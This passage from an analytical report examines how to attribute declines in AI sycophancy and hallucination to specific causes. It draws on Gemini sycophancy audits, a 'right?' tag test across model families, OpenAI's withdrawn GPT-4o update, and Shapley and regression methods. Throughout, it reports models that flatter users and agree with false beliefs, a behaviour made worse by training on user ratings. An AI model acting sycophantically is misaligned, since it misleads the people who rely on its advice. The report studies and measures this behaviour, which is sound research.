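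| Generation | Average, all conditions | Average, no added instruction | Flash model only, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.43 | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.83 | 2.64 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 1.48 | 2.01 | 1.53 |

Sycophancy rose in Gemini 2.5 and then fell almost to its earlier level, so there was no improvement over the three generations to explain. A sycophancy trend that starts with Gemini 2.5 starts at a peak, as does a hallucination trend that starts with o4-mini.

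Some of the pattern also comes from which models are in each average. Gemini 2.0 had no large Pro model, while Gemini 2.5's was the most sycophantic model in the audit. Among the Flash models, which exist in every generation, the improvement from 2.5 to 3.0 was 0.18 points instead of 0.35.

In Gemini 2.5, the Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash, but in Gemini 3.0 it was slightly less so. Keough suggests that a switch to direct preference optimization might partly explain the reversal, but cannot confirm that Google made the switch. Even confirming the switch would not show that it caused the reversal, because preference optimization had opposite effects on sycophancy in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

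Another possible explanation is that a developer changed its default instructions. The short instruction lowered the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, a larger change than any between generations, so a developer could produce a shift of this size quickly and without any training.

The rise and fall themselves seem real. Because the judge was itself a Gemini model, Keough had DeepSeek V3 rescore some of the responses. DeepSeek's scores were about half a point lower for every generation, so the Gemini judge was not favoring any one generation. Keough warns that the published margins of error are about 2.3 times too narrow because they ignore the repeated use of the same prompts, but the rise in Gemini 2.5 is large enough to remain clear after correcting for this.

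### Adding "right?" to a question

The Gemini audit has no comparison developer. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, gave one test to models from many developers, 45 in the July version of the study and 106 in the October version. It covers 20 decisions, such as what to name a cat. The model has to answer yes or no to a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") and to a version that asks for confirmation ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). Parikh asks about both options in each decision, which cancels out the model's own preference between them:

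tag effect = share of yes answers with "right?" − share of yes answers to the neutral question

In five of six model families, the effect reversed between an early model and a recent one.

| Family | Early model | Recent model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +4 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | −28 (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Claude | +7 (Claude 3 Haiku) | −39 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| Gemini | +4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | −9 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
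| Grok | +5 (Grok 4.20) | −3 (Grok 4.7) |
| Qwen | +16 (Qwen 2.5 72B) | −5 (Qwen 3.8 2.4T) |
| DeepSeek | 0 (R1) | +4 (V4 Pro) |

The evidence that newer models resist is better than the evidence that older models agree. Most of the early results are too small to be statistically significant. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, the newer models still resisted, but much of the older models' agreement disappeared, which suggests that the older models had a habit of answering yes.

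The reversal also depends on which neutral question is used. When Parikh asked "Should I go with Luna?" instead, both old and new models agreed less once "right?" was added, and there was no significant trend across releases. Newer models also still defer to users in other cases. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, 105 of the 106 models agreed more often, by 24 points on average. This helps explain why *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which measured how one-sided models' advice was, found no trend.

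Parikh reports "the change and not its cause." Newer models are generally more capable, and many other things changed with the release date. The sample is also effectively smaller than 106, because models from one developer share data and methods. For a claim about releases, Parikh therefore counts families instead of models. If each of the six families had been equally likely to move up or down, there would have been about an 11% chance of at least five moving down.

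Parikh's results also show how much difference-in-differences can depend on the comparison developer. Parikh identifies only one documented training change, the reward against sycophancy described in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. The tag effect was −8 for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, a change of zero. For DeepSeek, it rose from +5 in a March 2025 model to +21 in V3.2, so the estimated effect of OpenAI's reward with DeepSeek as the comparison is 0 − 16 = −16 points. For Google, it fell from +4 in Gemini 2.5 Pro to −22 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the estimate with Google as the comparison is 0 − (−26) = +26 points.

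The reward therefore seems to have lowered agreement by 16 points or raised it by 26, depending on which company is used to estimate what would have happened without it. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because the release dates don't line up well, several of the individual results are imprecise, and outsiders don't know whether DeepSeek or Google used similar training.

Parikh ran the test on checkpoints from four open training recipes and found no resistance to "right?" at any stage. The recent commercial models may have gone through a training step that these recipes lack, but the step cannot be identified from the checkpoints.

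### Two releases from one base model

Comparing releases is more informative when they share a pretrained model. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta made from the same base by updating the post-training. The newer model was about a tenth as likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Size and pretraining data cannot explain this difference, because they were the same for both models.

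The update still contained more than one change, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Pandey also trained two small models specifically against sycophancy, with placebo training as a control, and reduced it by 93% in one and 46% in the other. This shows that targeted training can have a large effect, but not that Meta used it.

### The GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o gives better evidence than an ordinary release because OpenAI later reversed it. According to OpenAI, the update began reaching users on Thursday, April 24, and had reached all of them by Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

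*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback." A few days later, OpenAI explained more fully that the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said each change "may have played a part" and believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings had probably made this worse, it thought, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had seen memory add to sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

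The reversal is strong evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem. In an ordinary before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed around the release date could be the real cause. Here, another cause would have had to appear with the update and disappear when OpenAI withdrew it a few days later. General progress in AI and shifts in who uses ChatGPT don't reverse within a week.

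It is unclear which of the individual changes caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI added and removed them together. Three changes allow eight combinations, but users only ever had all three changes or none. The outcome would look the same if the ratings had caused all of the sycophancy, or if each change had been harmless until combined with the others. OpenAI had tested the changes separately and they had looked beneficial, but its launch process had no sycophancy test, so those results provide little evidence about which one was responsible.

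Any improvement between Sunday night and Tuesday could have come from the new instructions or from the restored model. An investigator should therefore compare the days when the update was fully in place with the period after it was fully withdrawn.

Another weakness is that OpenAI's account gives no sycophancy scores for the two versions. The evidence is OpenAI's own judgment and a wave of complaints, which publicity can increase. Before the launch, OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. Such a test needs no assumption about trends if the company assigns users at random. But this test measured what users liked, and they liked the sycophantic model. Measuring sycophancy in the same test could have shown the problem before the launch.

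Withdrawing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o also removed only what that update had added. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, using a simplified form of interrupted time series that let the trend in each topic change direction only at major model releases. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about using it for mental health support, began to rise soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, almost a year before the update. Posts are an indirect measure of the model's behavior because they show what people choose to write about, and the paper doesn't present the result as proof of cause. But whatever started the rise was there before April 2025, so restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o would not have removed it.

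To find out which change made the model sycophantic, OpenAI would need an ablation of each one, scored on the same sycophancy test.

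## Dividing the improvement among several causes

Even if researchers ablated every technique, they might not be able to assign each one a single correct share of an improvement, because techniques often prevent the same errors.

### Five ways to divide 30 points

Suppose a chat product gives false answers to 40% of questions. Its developer adds abstention training and search, and also tests the product with only one of them.

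| False answers | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without abstention training | 40% | 16% |
| With abstention training | 24% | 10% |

Together, the two techniques lower the error rate by 30 points, from 40% to 10%. If we add abstention training first, it gets credit for 16 of those points (from 40% to 24%). If we add search first, the error rate falls to 16%, and abstention training gets credit for only the remaining 6 points. Search likewise gets credit for 24 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second. The 10 points whose credit depends on the order are errors that either technique could have prevented alone.

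Shapley shares avoid choosing an order. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide what a group earns among its members. A cause's share is its average contribution over every order in which the causes could have been added:

abstention training = (16 + 6) ÷ 2 = 11 points

search = (24 + 14) ÷ 2 = 19 points

This gives five ways to assign credit for the same four test results.

| Calculation | Abstention training | Search | Sum | What the figures describe |
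|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each to the old product | 16 | 24 | 40 | How much each helps a product that has neither |
| Remove each from the new product | 6 | 14 | 20 | How much worse the new product would be without each |
| Add abstention training, then search | 16 | 14 | 30 | How far errors fell at each step, if this was the real order |
| Add search, then abstention training | 6 | 24 | 30 | How far errors fell at each step, if this was the real order |
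| Shapley shares | 11 | 19 | 30 | Each technique's average over the two orders |

All of these figures are correct. A rival whose product has neither technique would gain roughly 16 points from abstention training alone. Without abstention training, false answers would be 6 points more common today. The removal figures add up to only 20 of the 30 points because they leave out the errors that either technique could prevent on its own.

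Assigning credit in the order the changes were made tends to favor the earliest ones. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had an AI agent improve an image classifier through about 100 experiments, each changing one thing. A single early change accounted for roughly 80% of the gain in accuracy on one test. That change may have been the best idea, but it also came when there were the most errors left to fix.

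Shapley shares always add up to the total, so they suit an investigator who has to give each technique a percentage (here 37% and 63%). But abstention training's 11-point share doesn't predict the result of any decision, because adding or removing the training doesn't make any version of this product 11 points better or worse.

The shares also depend on how the investigator lists the causes. Suppose we count search as two causes, a search engine and the training that teaches the model to use it, and neither has any effect without the other. The three causes can now be added in six orders. We credit abstention training with 6 points in the two orders where it comes last and 16 points in the other four. Its share, which is the average over all six, rises from 11 points to 12.7, although no error rate has changed.

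Much of the disagreement between the five calculations comes from measuring the improvement in percentage points. Abstention training removes 40% of the errors in a product without search and 37.5% in a product with it. If each technique removed the same proportion of errors whether or not the other was present, the product with both would have an error rate of 40% × 0.6 × 0.4 = 9.6%, very close to the 10% in the example. On a logarithmic scale, which turns proportions into sums, abstention training's share of the improvement is 37% if it is added first and 34% if it is added second, compared with 53% and 20% in percentage points. When proportions are this stable, they are better than percentage points for estimating the effect on another product.

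### Techniques that change each other's effects

The proportional rule doesn't always hold. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that giving models retrieved documents improved their overall performance but made them worse at abstaining. They often hallucinated when the documents didn't contain enough information to answer. Search can therefore undo part of what abstention training achieves, which would leave more errors than the rule predicts.

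The way a developer teaches abstention matters too. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned to abstain, giving each one retrieved documents. One method, Trust-Align, teaches a model to decline whenever the documents don't state the answer, even if the model could answer without them. Another, Abstain-R1, trains the model without documents. Fine-tuning made every model better at declining when it should, but also less likely to attempt questions it could have answered. With its own prompt, a small Abstain-R1 model had a correct abstention rate of 87.7% and attempted 73.1% of answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that abstention rate while attempting 78.7%. An ablation of abstention training run without search would not show these effects.

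Some techniques may work only in combination. Suppose the error rate is 40% with neither or only one of two techniques, and 20% with both. Adding either technique alone has no effect, but removing either one when both are in use raises the error rate by 20 points. The two removal effects add up to 40 points, twice the actual improvement. The Shapley shares would be 10 points each.

To detect interactions between techniques, researchers have to test them together. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding agent, which can be on or off in 16 combinations. It used eight of the 16, chosen so that each component's average effect could be estimated separately from interactions between pairs. If no three components interact, those averages equal the Shapley shares, with half as many combinations as a full test. A full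 test of ten techniques would require training models for 1,024 combinations, several times each, because two runs of the same recipe can differ.

The order in which a developer applies techniques can also matter. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) examined three changes to finished models: editing what they know, making them unlearn something, and compressing them. The order of these changes substantially affected the results. A Shapley calculation assumes that applying both techniques gives the same result in either order. If it doesn't, the investigator should use the result from the order the developer followed.

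### Rebuilding a 22,000-fold gain from its parts

The closest attempts to divide a real improvement among its causes are about capability, not safety. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that reduction with experiments.

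In one experiment, researchers started with a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error in predicting text. Most replacements increased the computation by less than a factor of two. For example, going back to an older way of encoding the positions of words increased it by a factor of 1.44, and going back to an older activation function (the formula that determines each unit's output) increased it by a factor of 1.17.

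Then they tested the changes together. Going from an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, to a modern Transformer made training 7.9 times more efficient at this scale, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains. Four refinements made after the first Transformers together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.33, compared with an expected 3.55.

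Gundlach and colleagues draw an analogy with putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Someone who ran that test would overestimate how much of the progress in cars came from engines. Removing one component at a time can therefore overstate a component's contribution, although it understated the contributions of both abstention training and search in the earlier example.

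Adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, such as better data, still left the total below 100-fold. Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. To measure this, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each type:

error above the lowest possible = A · C^(−α)

C is the computation used in training, and α describes how quickly the error falls as C grows. α was 0.093 for modern Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. With these values, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time computation increases tenfold. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives the following gains.

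| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The first two rows, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and it's uncertain because the experiments were much smaller than the models they are meant to explain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they made the same change another way, it ranged from 17 to more than 2 million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the conclusion that scale matters is much better supported than any of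 the totals.

The choice of baseline also affects the apparent rate of progress. In one series of increasingly large Transformers that all include the same improvement, efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% each year, but the models remain twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers of the same size. Similarly, a safety technique's effect can appear to grow because the technique is being compared with an outdated baseline.

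### Why small models can mislead about safety techniques

To divide a safety improvement in the same way, researchers would need a reliable figure for the total improvement on one test, an ablation of each important technique, and tests of the techniques in combination. They would also need results at several model sizes, because some safety techniques depend on scale too.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical content as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed it from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They then calculated how little training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, filtering out individual tokens was equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for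 filtering out whole documents. Both methods had less effect on smaller models, so an ablation using only small models would have understated their effect on larger ones.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), by contrast, training on attacks appeared to benefit large and small models proportionally, so large models kept whatever advantage they started with but didn't extend it. No standard correction converts a small-model result into a large-model one.

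Suppose abstention training lowers errors by 5 points in a model with 1 billion parameters and by 11 points in one with 100 billion. If the industry moved from small models to large ones while adopting the technique, an investigator who used only the small-model result would miss more than half of its effect in current models. But the other 6 points required both the training and the larger size. Dividing them poses the same problem as dividing the errors that either search or abstention training could prevent, and a Shapley calculation would assign 3 points to the training and 3 to the increase in size.

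### Dividing the variation among 809 models

Regression avoids the cost of new training runs by using differences between models that already exist. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation:

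ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β log(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

The left side of the equation is the score y of model *i*, expressed as log-odds so that it can rise or fall without limit. On the right, c is the computation used to train the model, δ is the progress that all developers shared by period *t*, and ν is the lasting advantage of developer *j*. The last term, ε, is everything else, such as an unusual choice in training that model. A tenfold increase in computation was associated with a rise of 0.79 in log-odds.

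The researchers used Shapley shares to divide the variation in scores among computation, period and developer. They added these factors to the regression in every possible order and averaged how much more of the variation each one explained.

| Source of variation | Share, all 809 models |
|---|---|
| Computation | 32% |
| Shared progress | 7% |
| Developer | 14% |
| Differences that the other three don't explain | 47% |

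These shares describe why models differ from each other, not why models improved. If abstention training halves errors, it explains none of the variation in a sample where every model has it, but may explain a lot in a sample where only half do. Its share depends on which models are sampled, even though it is equally effective in both samples. When Mertens and colleagues restricted their sample to 122 models from major developers, computation's share rose from 32% to 45%.

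They also split up the improvement itself by comparing the best model from the start of the period with the best from the end. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Computation contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the developer +0.3, and effects specific to the two models −1.3 (the figures are rounded). Computation accounts for more than the whole improvement. The model-specific effect is negative because GPT-4.5 used its computation less efficiently, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

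The +2.9 is easy to reproduce. GPT-4.5 used about 10^3.7 (roughly 5,000) times as much computation, and 3.7 × 0.79 is 2.9. But OpenAI has not published how much computation GPT-4.5 used, so that figure relies on an outsider's estimate. When the researchers left out models whose computation was estimated by the same source, DeepSeek V3 became the best late model, and computation's contribution fell to 1.5.

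### Why the regression may credit the wrong cause

These contributions are causal only if computation isn't correlated with something else that raises scores. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains that it probably is, because developers decide how much computation to use after seeing how good their methods are, for instance in small experiments. If developers with better methods also train on more data, a regression attributes part of the methods' benefit to the data. The bias could also go the other way, since a developer with much better methods may not need as much data to stay ahead.

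To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated results for the models in Ho and colleagues' study, with true progress set at 45% a year. When better methods tended to accompany more data (a correlation of 0.5), the regression estimated only 16.5%. With a correlation of −0.5, it estimated 93%. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions. But a rough comparison with controlled experiments suggested that the original study had overstated the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold, so some of the 22,000-fold gain may never have happened.

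*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) applied a similar regression to safety. The study gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and had another model judge whether each response violated medical ethics. For 45 open-weight models, it estimated the effects of size and release date in one regression. An increase of one standard deviation in size (on a log scale) was associated with a violation rate 10.5 points lower, and a release date one standard deviation later with a rate 13 points lower. After adjusting for both, the study found almost no difference between model families, although the sample had only four families.

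The 13 points attributed to release date combine the effects of everything that changed over time, from safety training to better data. The regression also leaves out commercial models, most of whose sizes are secret. Those models had a median violation rate of 23.7%, compared with 72.8% for open-weight models. An explanation of the industry's improvement that omits them could miss the most important techniques.

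To estimate what one technique contributed, an investigator would add a term τTᵢ to the regression, where T is 1 for models that had the technique and 0 for the others. This needs a record of which models had it. It also needs the technique to vary independently of the other terms:

- If every developer adopted it in the same period, the regression can't separate it from shared progress.
- If one developer always used it and the others never did, its effect is mixed with that developer's other advantages.
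- If developers used it only on their largest models, its effect is mixed with that of computation.

Adding a term for T multiplied by computation would show whether the technique works better in models trained with more computation. Whitfill's problem would remain, because developers also choose safety techniques after seeing how their models behave. One remedy Whitfill proposes is an experiment that assigns computation or algorithms at random. A developer could similarly assign a safety technique at random, at least among its small models.

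### How epidemiologists divided a fall in deaths

Medicine offers a more practical model. If American death rates from coronary heart disease had stayed at their 1980 level, 341,745 more people aged 25 to 84 would have died of it in 2000 than actually did. Ford, Ajani and colleagues (2007), in *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000*, divided this decline between medical treatments and changes in risk factors such as smoking. For each treatment, they calculated:

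deaths prevented = patients × share who received the treatment × reduction in risk × death rate

In 2000, for example, hospitals admitted about 102,280 men aged 55 to 64 with heart attacks. Of these, 84% received aspirin, which trials had shown to lower the risk of death by 15%, and the expected death rate within a year was 5.4%. Aspirin therefore prevented about 696 deaths in this group (102,280 × 0.84 × 0.15 × 0.054).

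They made further adjustments to avoid counting the same benefit twice. Where doctors had already used a treatment widely in 1980, they subtracted the deaths it was preventing then. For patients who received several treatments, they combined the effects proportionally:

combined reduction = 1 − (1 − reduction from A) × (1 − reduction from B)

Abstention training alone removes 40% of errors and search alone removes 60%, so this gives a combined reduction of 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 76%, the same as the drop in the error rate from 40% to 9.6%.

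Treatments accounted for about 47% of the decline in deaths and risk factors for about 44%, which left roughly a tenth unexplained. The risk-factor share is a net figure, because lower cholesterol, lower blood pressure and less smoking prevented many deaths while rising body weight and diabetes caused about 59,000 additional deaths. An account of AI safety should likewise include negative contributions, such as increased sycophancy from training on user feedback.

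The near-even split is less precise than it looks. When Ford and colleagues set every input to its lowest or highest plausible value, their estimate of the deaths prevented by treatments ranged from 58,065 to 347,395, and the higher figure is more than the whole decline. They also assumed that treatments worked as well in ordinary practice as in trials, adjusting only for patients who didn't take their medicine properly. They acknowledge that this may have overstated the benefit.

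Treatments are also hard to separate from risk factors, because drugs can lower risk factors such as cholesterol and blood pressure. Guo, Cutler and colleagues, in *Why Have We Been Dying Less from Coronary Heart Disease*, repeated the analysis to correct the risk-factor estimates for changes in medication. Similarly, listing "abstention training" and "more abstention" as separate causes of a fall in false answers would count one effect twice.

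Most of the inputs have counterparts for AI, but outsiders have good data on few of them.

| Input for coronary deaths | Counterpart for false answers | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Death rates in 1980 and 2000 | Error rates of old and new models on the same test | Results for some tests |
| Effects of treatments in trials | Effects of techniques in ablations | Results mostly for small open models |
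| Number of patients with each diagnosis | Number of queries of each kind | Very little |
| Share of patients treated in 1980 and 2000 | Share of queries handled by models with the technique, at both dates | Almost nothing |

The largest gap is in the last row. For aspirin use, Ford and colleagues could draw on a study of more than 1.5 million heart attack patients. No comparable public record shows which commercial models had abstention training, when they got it, or how many queries they handled, and even a perfect ablation can't provide that information.

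Separate adoption figures for each technique would still not be enough, because the industry's error rate also depends on how often the techniques are used together. In the earlier example, the product's error rate was 40% with neither technique, 24% or 16% with only one, and 10% with both. Suppose that models with abstention training handle half of the industry's queries and models with search also handle half. If these are the same queries, half of all queries have an error rate of 10% and the rest 40%, for an average of 25%. If they are different queries, half have an error rate of 24% and half 16%, for an average of 20%. The industry's error rate falls by 15 points in the first case and 20 in the second, although each technique is equally effective and equally common in both. Ford and colleagues had to allow for a similar overlap, since about half of the patients who had bypass surgery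 had already had a heart attack.

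## What developers would have to disclose

Developers hold most of the facts that investigators lack. A company knows which techniques it used on each of its models, how many queries each model handles and how much computation went into training it. It has probably also tested many of its techniques on smaller models. Some of these facts would help investigators far more than others, and disclosing some would harm a company much more, so it matters which ones outsiders ask for first.

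### Which disclosure permits which test

The table ranks nine disclosures by how much they would settle, weighed against what they would cost and reveal.

| | Disclosure | What outsiders could then test | Cost to the developer | What rivals or attackers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With-and-without comparisons, with the number of runs | Whether the technique lowered failures in this model by more than chance | Low for experiments already done, high for pretraining | Which techniques work, and how well |
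| 2 | Dated record of the techniques in each model, with its share of queries | Adopters against non-adopters, and the technique's share of an industry-wide decline | Very low | The outline of the recipe, and market data |
| 3 | Results with search and filters off | How much of the improvement is in the model | Low | Weak points that the filters cover |
| 4 | Results at each training stage | Which stage a change came from | Low | Little |
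| 5 | Training computation and pretraining loss | Whether scale explains the improvement | Very low | How far ahead or behind the company is |
| 6 | Overlap checks against test sets | Whether leaked questions raised the score | Low | A little about the training data |
| 7 | Failed techniques | How far published results overstate what techniques do | Low | Dead ends to avoid |
| 8 | Continued access to retired models | Old and new models on the same new questions | Moderate, every year | Nothing new, but old weaknesses stay usable |
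| 9 | Checkpoints before and after safety training | Almost anything | Low | How to get a capable model without its protections |

The ranking is a judgment, and the items in the middle could easily be in a different order. With-and-without comparisons come first because they test the release claim directly and leading developers have published only a handful. Results at each training stage are weaker evidence. If false answers fall from 33% to 21% during reinforcement learning, the result doesn't show which of the developer's changes in that stage caused the drop.

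The dated record comes second because no experiment can replace it. Checkpoints come last only because sharing them is risky. A model without safety training will often help with dangerous requests, as well as guess at facts it doesn't know, such as birthdays. For research on hallucination, a developer could avoid most of that danger by sharing a model that had all of its training except the technique being studied.

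A dispute about capability shows the kind of question that dated records could help settle. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, splits the trend by company and finds that OpenAI's models accounted for this speed-up, while Anthropic's had a similar one only in late 2025. Some people attribute the later speed-up to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If both companies published the dates when they began using it, anyone could check whether those dates fit this explanation.

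Dates can't separate the effects of changes that arrive together, however. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, points out that within the same few months developers let models use more computation when answering, relied more on reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning. One of Epoch AI's four measures offers a clue. Scores on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools did not start rising faster, possibly because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task. Someone investigating a safety technique can make a similar comparison, for example by tracking a failure that the technique should not affect. If that failure declines just as quickly, something else is probably responsible.

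### What METR could infer from OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a series of measurements that companies usually keep private. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text that it hasn't seen:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

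According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.8 means about 45%.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, which covered 13 models and came from one fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

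OpenAI used the same sample throughout, so a change of test can't explain the acceleration. The size of the acceleration is less certain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the sample is small, as OpenAI admits, and that the figures may not account for GPT-4o's new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). If the new tokenizer cuts code into longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and uncorrected figures would understate OpenAI's progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look too sharp.

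METR could not tell from these figures why loss began to fall faster. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes the unexciting explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that other explanations have to improve on it. Developers could do much to answer the question by disclosing how much computation they used for each model and when they made each change to the recipe.

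*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) has already used computation data in this way. It drew on more than 200 published evaluations to separate the contribution of scale from that of better algorithms, although developers' own choices may have biased the estimate.

Loss also doesn't directly measure safety, because it depends only on pretraining. Models learn to be honest and harmless later, during reinforcement learning (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Loss doesn't directly measure capability either. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

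Even so, the record could help with attribution, because a post-training technique cannot change the loss of the pretrained model it starts from. An investigator can therefore compare models with equal loss without removing part of the technique's effect, whereas comparing finished models with equal test scores would remove some of it. For example, the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If false answers on the same test fell over that period, the kind of pretraining progress that loss on computer code can detect is an unlikely explanation. But a model could learn many more birthdays without getting better at predicting code, so loss on encyclopedia articles would be more useful for studying hallucination.

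Outsiders can make this comparison for open-weight models if the pretrained version is public. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores rise 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores (95% interval 35% to 75%). About half the pace of progress would therefore remain if pretraining loss stopped falling. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed commercial models. Repeating the analysis with hallucination rates in place of capability scores would give direct evidence of how much of the decline in hallucinations came from outside pretraining.

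Anthropic published its loss curve twelve days after OpenAI. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. But Techkoll reports that the companies measured loss on different data, so nobody can compare the two series directly. Anthropic's disclosure would have been much more useful if the companies had first agreed on a common sample.

### What developers publish now

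The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used some different indicators and included new companies, which may explain part of the fall. That year, companies revealed least about their training data, their training computation, and how people use their models after release, all of which an investigator needs. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose far more than the average.

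Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, work out what researchers can and cannot learn from closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. They describe three problems:

- **Versioning:** the developer can change or withdraw the model, so a past result may not apply to the model that has the same name today.
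- **Credit assignment:** the answer may owe as much to search, hidden instructions or a filter as to the model.
- **Information restriction:** the service returns text, but usually not the full set of probabilities behind it or the model's internal activity.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is enough to show that a behavior can occur, but generally not enough to evaluate a model, compare it with another, or find out which design choice caused a behavior. Companies could partly address this by letting users choose an exact version and keeping it available, but the researchers know of none that does so with suitable guarantees. Open weights allow sound evaluation and comparison, but questions about the effect of training data often also require the data, training checkpoints, or several training runs with different seeds.

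The advice to use an open-weight model whenever possible is sensible for most research, but people who want to explain the industry's improvement have to explain what happened in closed models. They could also learn more about the effect of abstention training from two closed models, one with it and one without, than from the weights of a finished open model, which don't include the version that never had the training. The company would have to keep both closed models unchanged and switch off all the systems around them.

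The most open projects publish their data, training code and checkpoints as well as their weights. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as examples. This access let outsiders find leaked test questions in Olmo 3's training data and follow sycophancy through its training stages.

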